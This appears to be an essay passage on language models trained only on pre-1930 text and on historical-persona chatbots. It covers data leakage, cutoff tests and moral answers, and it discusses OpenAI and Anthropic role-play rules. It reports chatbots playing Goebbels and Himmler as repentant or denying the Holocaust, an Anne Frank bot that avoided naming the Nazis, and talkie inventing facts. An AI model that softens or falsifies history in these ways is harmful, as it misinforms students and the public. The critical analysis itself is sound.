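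Wrong dates are one source of later text in the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's errors to library records that date a series by its first volume. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume that mentions the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 was recorded as older than it was. An early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. It said that the Act had "expanded freedom of choice", so a model with a 1913 cutoff had picked up a later period's approval of the Act along with the event itself. Checking every date by hand is impractical for a large collection, and *Lüshi-1840* used a language model to sort its books by date.

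A correctly dated book can still contain later text. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a book from 1925 that gains a new preface in 1960, and editors also add footnotes. These additions may be the worst kind of leak for moral questions. A modern editor introducing a defence of slavery usually condemns it, and a model trained on the volume learns that condemnation as though it were part of the old book.

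Text recognition can also add errors. Books from 1930 exist on paper, so a program has to read scanned pages. Older programs make many mistakes. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "Emerald City" appears as "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. A simple clean-up raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer programs, built on modern AI models, read scans more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page, so the team is developing its own system for old print.

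Post-training again brings in the present, because the judge is a modern model, Claude. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, the smaller version spoke in lists, like a web article. Lists are easy to notice, but if Claude also slightly preferred the milder of two answers about flogging or race, talkie's morals would shift towards the present without any visible sign in its prose. The published ratings cover only how well it follows instructions. The team hopes eventually to replace Claude with judges made from its own period models.

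### Measuring what leaked

Developers check a cutoff partly by measuring how much later events surprise the model. Luo and colleagues took descriptions of historical events from Wikipedia and calculated

bits per byte = L / (n × ln 2)

where L is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole description, and n is its length in bytes (about one per letter). A score of 1 means that the model gave each byte, on average, a probability of one half. Higher scores mean more surprise.

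TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for events after it, and talkie's averaged 1.14 and 1.61. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the same decades. The cutoffs are therefore real, but a few later volumes could have leaked into the training data without changing these averages much.

The team also asked direct questions about 1,744 events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct fact that was not in the question. Under the relaxed standard, the year did not matter. The table shows the percentage of events that each conversational model could answer questions about.

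| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM (larger question set) | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Talkie's 0.9 per cent is about nine events out of 1,025. Such a low rate is reassuring for talkie, which could answer questions about half of the earlier events, but less so for TypewriterLM, which by the strict standard recalled only one in sixteen of the events it was supposed to know. A model that recalls so little of the text it was meant to learn from may have absorbed much more later material than direct questions reveal.

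Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into the training data, and that their tests would miss them. Unlike an event, an opinion usually can't be tied to a date. If TypewriterLM's answers favoured votes for women, the model could have learned that from a preface written in 1960 or from a suffragist writing in 1910. Finding out which would require tracing the answer to its source documents, as the team did for Czecho-Slovakia.

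### Answers on moral questions

*Time Machine Experiments* provides the most systematic evidence, with twelve verdicts on subjects such as married women's work and hitting a child. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. Levine and colleagues publish no test of talkie's morals, only a notice that it reflects the values of its texts and may offend. Göttlich and colleagues state that their models reproduce a period's moral judgements more reliably than prompted models do, but their article gives no figures. TypewriterLM's developers tested which meanings it gives to words like "coach" and "train", but left social values for later work.

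The published samples show why a single answer is weak evidence. When someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, it answered that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. A hopeful newspaper reader of 1930 might have said the same. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes another user's session in which talkie predicted that a world war would break out in 1936. Either answer could look convincing on its own, and only asking many times would show which one the model usually gives.

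Talkie also makes things up. Highload reports that it described the Nazis as an antisemitic, authoritarian party, which it could have learned from a 1930 newspaper, but named their leader as Hermann Josef von Hitler, born in 1870. Readers can catch a false name, but they have no similar way to catch a moral opinion that the model has made up to fill a gap, since it is written in the same confident old prose as the opinions that do come from the period.

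Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack have published a critical analysis of the language model talkie. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a report in a Hungarian history magazine, calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist in its headline, and states that the three researchers found serious methodological and historical distortions. These are separate complaints, because a racist answer may accurately reflect a book from 1910. The answer distorts history if it expresses racist views that few people held at the time, or if the model leaves out the people who argued against them.

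### Limits on offensive output

Developers disagree about who should see such answers. Anyone can download talkie or chat with it on its website, where the notice is the main precaution. Luo and colleagues also released TypewriterLM openly, and they promise safety warnings and guardrails in later versions. Göttlich's team treats racism and misogyny in the output as something for scholars to study. SourcePulse lists the team's models as not yet public and reports that the team will give only researchers access. Daily.dev describes a somewhat more open plan, in which the team publishes its data and models with a framework for sensitive content.

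If developers train a period model to decline or soften offensive replies, they add the kind of modern judgement they built the model to avoid. A separate output filter would leave the model unchanged. Users would still get a selective view, but a researcher could switch the filter off.

### Can old texts stand in for past people?

Michael Varnum and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that models trained on old text could substitute for populations that researchers can no longer survey. They hoped the models would reproduce the "collective mentality of the historical people whose writings were used to build them", as quoted by Underwood and colleagues.

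The proposal has several strengths. There were no opinion polls in 1850, and writing is most of what remains of people's opinions from that time. People also reveal attitudes when writing about something else, as in the 1910 book on Argentina that paired women with luxury. A historian can read only a small selection of such books, but researchers can train a model on hundreds of thousands of texts, including patents and court reports, which were not written to impress later readers. They can then put the same question to models trained on text from several dates, which is how Göttlich and colleagues hope to extend measures of attitudes back in time.

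Part of this can be tested. Researchers could ask Ranke-4B's 1939 and 1946 models the questions Gallup asked in the years just before their cutoffs. Talkie can't be tested this way because its text ends before polling began. If the two Ranke-4B models came close to the poll results, including the share of people on each side, that would be some reason to trust the 1913 model on questions that no poll covered.

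Poibeau (2026), whom Underwood and colleagues cite, doubts that a model of texts is a model of the minds that produced them. The doubt applies even to a complete, unbiased archive, because people write and speak for a purpose, as Captain Macnamara did before his jury. Clergymen wrote against duelling as part of their work, while an officer who thought that a gentleman must fight had little reason to publish an essay about it. A model trained on everything they wrote would learn how often each view got into print. It would also learn only which words follow which, so it could not distinguish a sincere writer from a hypocrite who used the same words.

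In Göttlich and colleagues' account, a scholar named Ahmad also warned at their workshop that period models depend on which papers survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate, and so may repeat colonial hierarchies. Underwood and colleagues add that compressing documents into one model may smooth out the differences between them. According to SourcePulse's summary of Ranke-4B, the models represent published text, not public opinion. Such a model might still show fairly well what an author could print in 1913 without having to defend it, but it gives much weaker evidence about what share of people agreed.

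The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, raises a different problem in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. He asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One reply named Buchanan as president and said Lincoln was expected to succeed him. When he asked 70 times about its profession, age and home, the people it described were overwhelmingly men, many of them in London. Slavery was still legal in much of the United States in 1860, and by 1930 American women had been voting nationally for ten years, so answers from a model that moves between those dates do not represent the public of either.

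The same objection applies to the other period models. In the discussion *On what data is it trained?*, a commenter points out that "up to 1913" could include everything since Homer, although Ranke-4B's developers describe interviewing educated people of 1913. TypewriterLM's text comes mostly from the nineteenth century. Training on a single decade would make a model represent a more precise date but leave much less text, and these models already have too little.

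Breen suspects that part of talkie's Victorian manner comes from post-training. He thinks the base model knows the 1920s well, but that the etiquette manuals made the chat version sound late Victorian. Those manuals also cover how people ought to behave, so they may have influenced the model's moral advice as well as its manners. He suggests post-training the same base model on Old Bailey trials to get a quite different speaker. If he is right, moral views that seem to belong to an era depend partly on which texts the developer chose.

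He still thinks period models are useful for exploring the assumptions and authorities that a writer of the time took for granted, but he warns against treating them as a replacement for historical sources. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot can report what Lincoln privately felt, since a model learns from people's published words and has no access to their inner lives.

Underwood and colleagues question whether ignorance of the present is an advantage. They draw on Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher of interpretation, who argued that readers cannot step out of their own time, and that they come to understand an old text by noticing where its assumptions differ from theirs. By this reasoning, a model that knows both past and present may do better than one that knows only the past, because it can recognise an anachronism and remove it. Futurism quotes Duvenaud as saying that Talkie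 is not yet capable enough to work out its own cutoff date.

Göttlich's team could answer that recognising hindsight and setting it aside are different skills. The experiments with prompted cutoffs support this, since models often used later events that the question had not mentioned. *Chronologic* reports evidence for both sides. Leading modern models wrote much better period passages than talkie, but they have also had far more training of every kind. Talkie was better than its modern twin at picking out the authentic passage.

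The twin would also make a fair test for morals. Researchers could ask talkie and the twin about a wife's wages or capital punishment, telling the twin to answer as an English speaker of 1930, and have historians compare each model's reasons with what people wrote at the time. If the twin did as well as talkie, prompting would be the cheaper way to get a period's morals. If it reverted to modern morals, the modern text would have to be the cause, since nobody has trained the twin to be polite.

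## Historical chatbots in use and the rules that govern them

People who want to question somebody from the past are more likely to meet a historical character in a phone app, on a school's learning platform or in a museum than to download talkie. In these settings, a company has put a persona prompt in front of a modern model. Most of what the public knows about these characters comes from journalists and users who tried them and published the replies. People seldom post unremarkable answers, and a screenshot can show that a failure happened once but not how often it happens.

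### The apologetic Nazis of 2023

Historical Figures Chat, an app by the San Jose software engineer Sidhant Chadda, advertised conversations with more than 20,000 notable people, according to Bunk's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*. It drew wide attention in January 2023, mostly because of the people it included. Vice found that the app was marketed to children as well as adults. Users had to pay 500 coins, or $15.99, to talk to Hitler, but they could talk to Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, for free.

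The Goebbels character told Vice's reporter that he felt very bad about the "persecution of the Jews". The Stalin character took credit for "many great ideas" and regretted not doing more to ensure that Soviet citizens were treated equally. A user quoted in The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* joked that he had learned a lot about "this Himmler guy and how he regrets everything he did". The Jerusalem Post describes a different fault, in which the Himmler and Goebbels characters denied that the two men had taken part in the Holocaust.

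In October 1943, Himmler told a meeting of SS generals at Posen that exterminating the Jews was a hard duty, that his men had stayed decent while carrying it out, and that nobody would ever speak of it in public. The app's apology is therefore a reversion. The denial is harder to classify because Himmler did mean to keep the killing secret, so an accurate portrayal of him might well include lying to a stranger who asked about it. A student who received that lie without explanation would still have been badly misinformed.

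The Forward quotes Zane Cooper, an early critic of the app, asking whether the "AI ghost of Henry Ford" would be honest with history students about the carmaker's antisemitism. His answer was "a profound no". Ford's newspaper ran a long series of attacks on Jews in the early 1920s, but in 1927 he signed a public apology drafted by the Jewish leader Louis Marshall. A chatbot Ford who apologises would therefore be wrong for 1921 but have some basis for 1927, though historians have doubted that the real Ford meant it. The app offered Ford's name without a date, so users could not choose which period of his life the chatbot should represent.

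These answers are weak evidence about models in general. The testers sought out the worst people on the list, the app had few users at the time, and any model available in January 2023 is long out of date. The cause of the answers is also unclear. The Forward could not reach Chadda, but thought a Reddit discussion he had started hinted at why the app played down controversial views. If he had told it to avoid offence, the apologies came at least partly from his instructions. Newer models still played wicked characters worse than good ones on the villain benchmark, which suggests that the app's model would have tended to play down such views even without those instructions.

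### Anne Frank and Hedy Lamarr

Later products have mostly portrayed people whose actions need no excuse. The Musée d'Orsay in Paris introduced a talking Van Gogh in 2023, and the Salvador Dalí Museum in Florida introduced a talking Dalí in 2024. Khan Academy's tutoring program can play Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and led others out of it. The documented failures of such characters are less obvious than a Goebbels chatbot apologizing.

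In early 2025, a user asked the Anne Frank character on SchoolAI, an American classroom platform, who was responsible for her death. The chatbot did not name the Nazis, and recommended learning from the past instead of assigning blame. The question is awkward for any simulation, because the real Anne Frank stopped writing in August 1944 and died in a camp early the next year. But her diary shows how she felt about the people she was hiding from. In October 1942 she wrote that no two groups in the world were greater enemies than the Germans and the Jews. Her best-known line, about people being good at heart, comes from July 1944, and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of it may well base its whole portrayal of her on that line.

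A chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-born film star and inventor, failed in a similar way at an exhibition in Bergen in 2024. It ran for 25 days on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and was supposed to speak as if it were 1951. Its maker had given it 64 instructions, including one to mention that Lamarr's parents had opposed her first marriage because her husband, an arms manufacturer, had links to Mussolini and Hitler. In conversation, it said only that the marriage was difficult. It left out Nazism, antisemitism and her Jewish family unless visitors asked very precisely, and it answered a question about her heritage with a remark about culture and resilience.

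The instruction about her parents shows that putting a fact in the prompt does not guarantee that it will reach the user. The silence about her family is more ambiguous. Lamarr is said to have hidden her Jewish origins even from her children, so an accurate portrayal of her in 1951 might also have changed the subject when a stranger asked. Lamarr would have been concealing her origins, whereas the chatbot was probably avoiding a delicate topic, but a visitor could not have told which from the reply.

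Benjamin Breen, the historian who tested talkie, calls the genre of chatting with Abraham Lincoln a ruse. He writes in Res Obscura that a model told to act like Lincoln adds some nineteenth-century diction, but "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot" built to help people today.

### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these affect what a period character may say. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system rules come next, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Guidelines come last, and even an implied request can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user's request for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

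Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the 29 October 2026 version of ChatGPT's rules, under which the model should answer objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks the person would like to hear. The prompt "Answer as a British officer of 1800" may not be explicit enough, because it names a speaker without stating his view of, for example, flogging. A student can remove the doubt by asking for the view that most such officers held, in the officer's own words and without modern comment.

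OpenAI has also been fairly permissive about subject matter. When it released an earlier version of its Model Spec in February 2025, it said that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through that version's rules one by one, including an instruction to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. A defence of duelling, or of a husband's right to his wife's wages, seems to fall well within these limits.

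Younger students face tighter rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the version of 18 December 2025 added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in "self-harm, sexualized or violent immersive roleplay". A fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot playing a planter to explain himself may run into this rule when the conversation turns to whipping, as may one who wants to act out a duel. A pupil can still ask what planters did and how they justified it, because describing events from outside is not immersive. OpenAI clarified its principles for teenagers again on 18 August 2026.

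On a school platform, both the student and the platform's maker give the model instructions. The maker counts as the developer, and its instructions prevail when they conflict with the user's. SchoolAI could tell a model to avoid blame, and a student could not undo that. Because students see only the answer, they cannot tell whether a bland one comes from the model's training, OpenAI's rules or the platform's hidden prompt.

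These rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI, when it released the October 2026 version, said its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. The rules described here also govern only what a character may say, so a model could portray every Victorian as a mild progressive without breaking any of them.

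### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning claims Claude makes in its own voice. Lines spoken in a role the user has set up do not count as lies, and explanations given within a framework that is clear from context, such as what a religious teaching means to believers, do not either. So a Claude model that argues as a Stoic, or as an officer who would fight a duel, is not claiming that the argument is right. It should break character if someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI.

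Anthropic compares Claude in a role to an actor, who takes on a character's manner while keeping his own values. But unlike an actor, Claude has to write its own lines, and the values it is supposed to keep may affect the lines it comes up with.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue, and judges that the October 2026 revision probably widened this difference. Whether rules or character training produces a more faithful portrayal of a Victorian is an open question. A rule that permits repugnant opinions on request is at least easy to state, while a model trained to have good character has to learn that voicing such opinions can help the person who asked.

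### Softened or faithful?

ForkLog reports that Chadda thought apps like his could introduce children to the past in a new way and would be especially useful for younger pupils. Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has similarly defended its historical characters, arguing that an imperfect tool is better than none. A pupil who would never read a collection of letters may enjoy questioning a Harriet Tubman chatbot for half an hour.

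Historians object that the pupil may come away knowing less than before. If a chatbot playing Himmler repents, the pupil is wrongly taught that an organiser of the Holocaust came to see it as a crime. This excuses him and hides what his Posen speech shows, that a man can organise mass murder and think himself decent. Softening the views of ordinary people also misleads pupils. If every simulated Englishman of 1850 thinks a wife should keep her wages, a pupil cannot understand why Parliament did not begin changing the law until 1870.

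Historically faithful answers can also hurt people. A chatbot that persuasively defends slavery to a fourteen-year-old whose ancestors were slaves differs from a page in a source book because it can respond to the student's objections. Its answers can also be shared as screenshots outside the classroom, without the teacher's comments. The families of the dead may object too. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped users of its video generator Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained of disrespectful clips. Those were videos and mostly mockery, but even a respectful speech invented in King's name could offend his children.

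Even a simulated Ford that accurately expresses Ford's opinions can produce sentences he never spoke. Historical novelists also invent dialogue, but their readers know they are reading fiction. In Popular Science's *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous*, the historian Ekaterina Babintseva makes the related complaint that Historical Figures presented knowledge as "some kind of unique, uncanny AI voice", when that knowledge came from many people's complicated experiences.

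Separating wording from stance resolves part of this dispute. A teacher can have a planter speak without slurs or detailed descriptions of flogging, provided that he still defends slavery and gives the reasons planters gave. School editions of old books have long made similar cuts. Changing a character's position is what misleads pupils, so a product that made its Himmler polite but unrepentant would have been less harmful than one that made him sorry.

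That reply does not address the concerns about descendants or invented words. The better answer to those is often to choose another speaker. "An officer of about 1800" has no descendants to offend and left no real words that invented ones could be confused with. Breen suggests building such people from probate inventories, parish records, account books and court testimony, so that a class could hear a thousand plausible French artisans, shopkeepers and priests argue about the monarchy. He adds that the result would be structured speculation and would not tell anyone what happened in 1789. For Himmler, no simulation is needed, because recordings of the Posen speech survive and a pupil can read what he said.

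### Framing outside the role

Most defenders of faithful portrayal want safeguards around it. Historical Figures already opened every chat by warning of possible inaccuracies and inviting users to check the facts, according to ForkLog. This did very little for users talking to Goebbels, because they could not tell from a general warning that his apology in particular was false.

A more useful frame is specific and stays outside the character's speech. For the officer on duelling, it might read:

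> This officer is invented. His argument follows Captain Macnamara's statement to a jury in 1803. English law treated killing in a duel as murder, and many clergymen agreed.

The officer can then speak without interruption. Unlike a disclaimer that breaks character, the note protects a pupil without spoiling the portrayal, and it shows her where to look if she doubts him. Similarly, the International Council of Museums' code of ethics requires museums to mark copies permanently as facsimiles.

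Pairing answers with sources goes further, and Breen has tried a version of it. He gave a present-day model a list of the concepts that preoccupied Sir Thomas Browne, a seventeenth-century physician and writer, along with Browne's ways of establishing knowledge, rather than just telling it to be Browne. In the resulting conversation, terms that occur in Browne's *Pseudodoxia Epidemica* were underlined. The underlining shows that Browne used a term, but he might have rejected the sentence around it. For moral questions, a product would need to link each opinion to a passage that expresses it, and someone would have to read the passage, because a model can cite a real source for a claim the source does not support.

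A pupil may skip the framing note, and anyone who wants to make mischief can crop it out. Some teachers will reasonably conclude that a few pages of Macnamara's trial serve the same purpose with less trouble. The stronger case for the chatbot is that a pupil can object, ask a follow-up question and find out how the officer would have answered her own argument, which she can't do with the trial record. But the model also has the least evidence to draw on for those answers.

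### What pupils take away

The debate over using historical chatbots in schools has so far relied mostly on screenshots and on adults' guesses about children. The experiment on perceived moral decline suggests that these guesses have some basis, but its participants were adults, and it did not test whether they had learned what people of the period thought.

A fairly simple classroom trial could randomly assign pupils to one of three half-hour lessons on duelling. One group would question a reverted officer who thinks no insult is worth a life, another would question a faithful officer with the note above, and the third would read Macnamara's statement and a sermon against duelling. A month later, all the pupils would say why an officer might have fought, who condemned him for it, and how sure they are. They would also rate their contempt for people of the time, since critics of faithful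 portrayal fear that it spreads contempt. If the second group understood the officer's reasons no better than the third, schools would have little reason to pay for the chatbot. If the first group confidently reported that officers of 1800 disapproved of duels, that would be the first measured harm from a softened answer.
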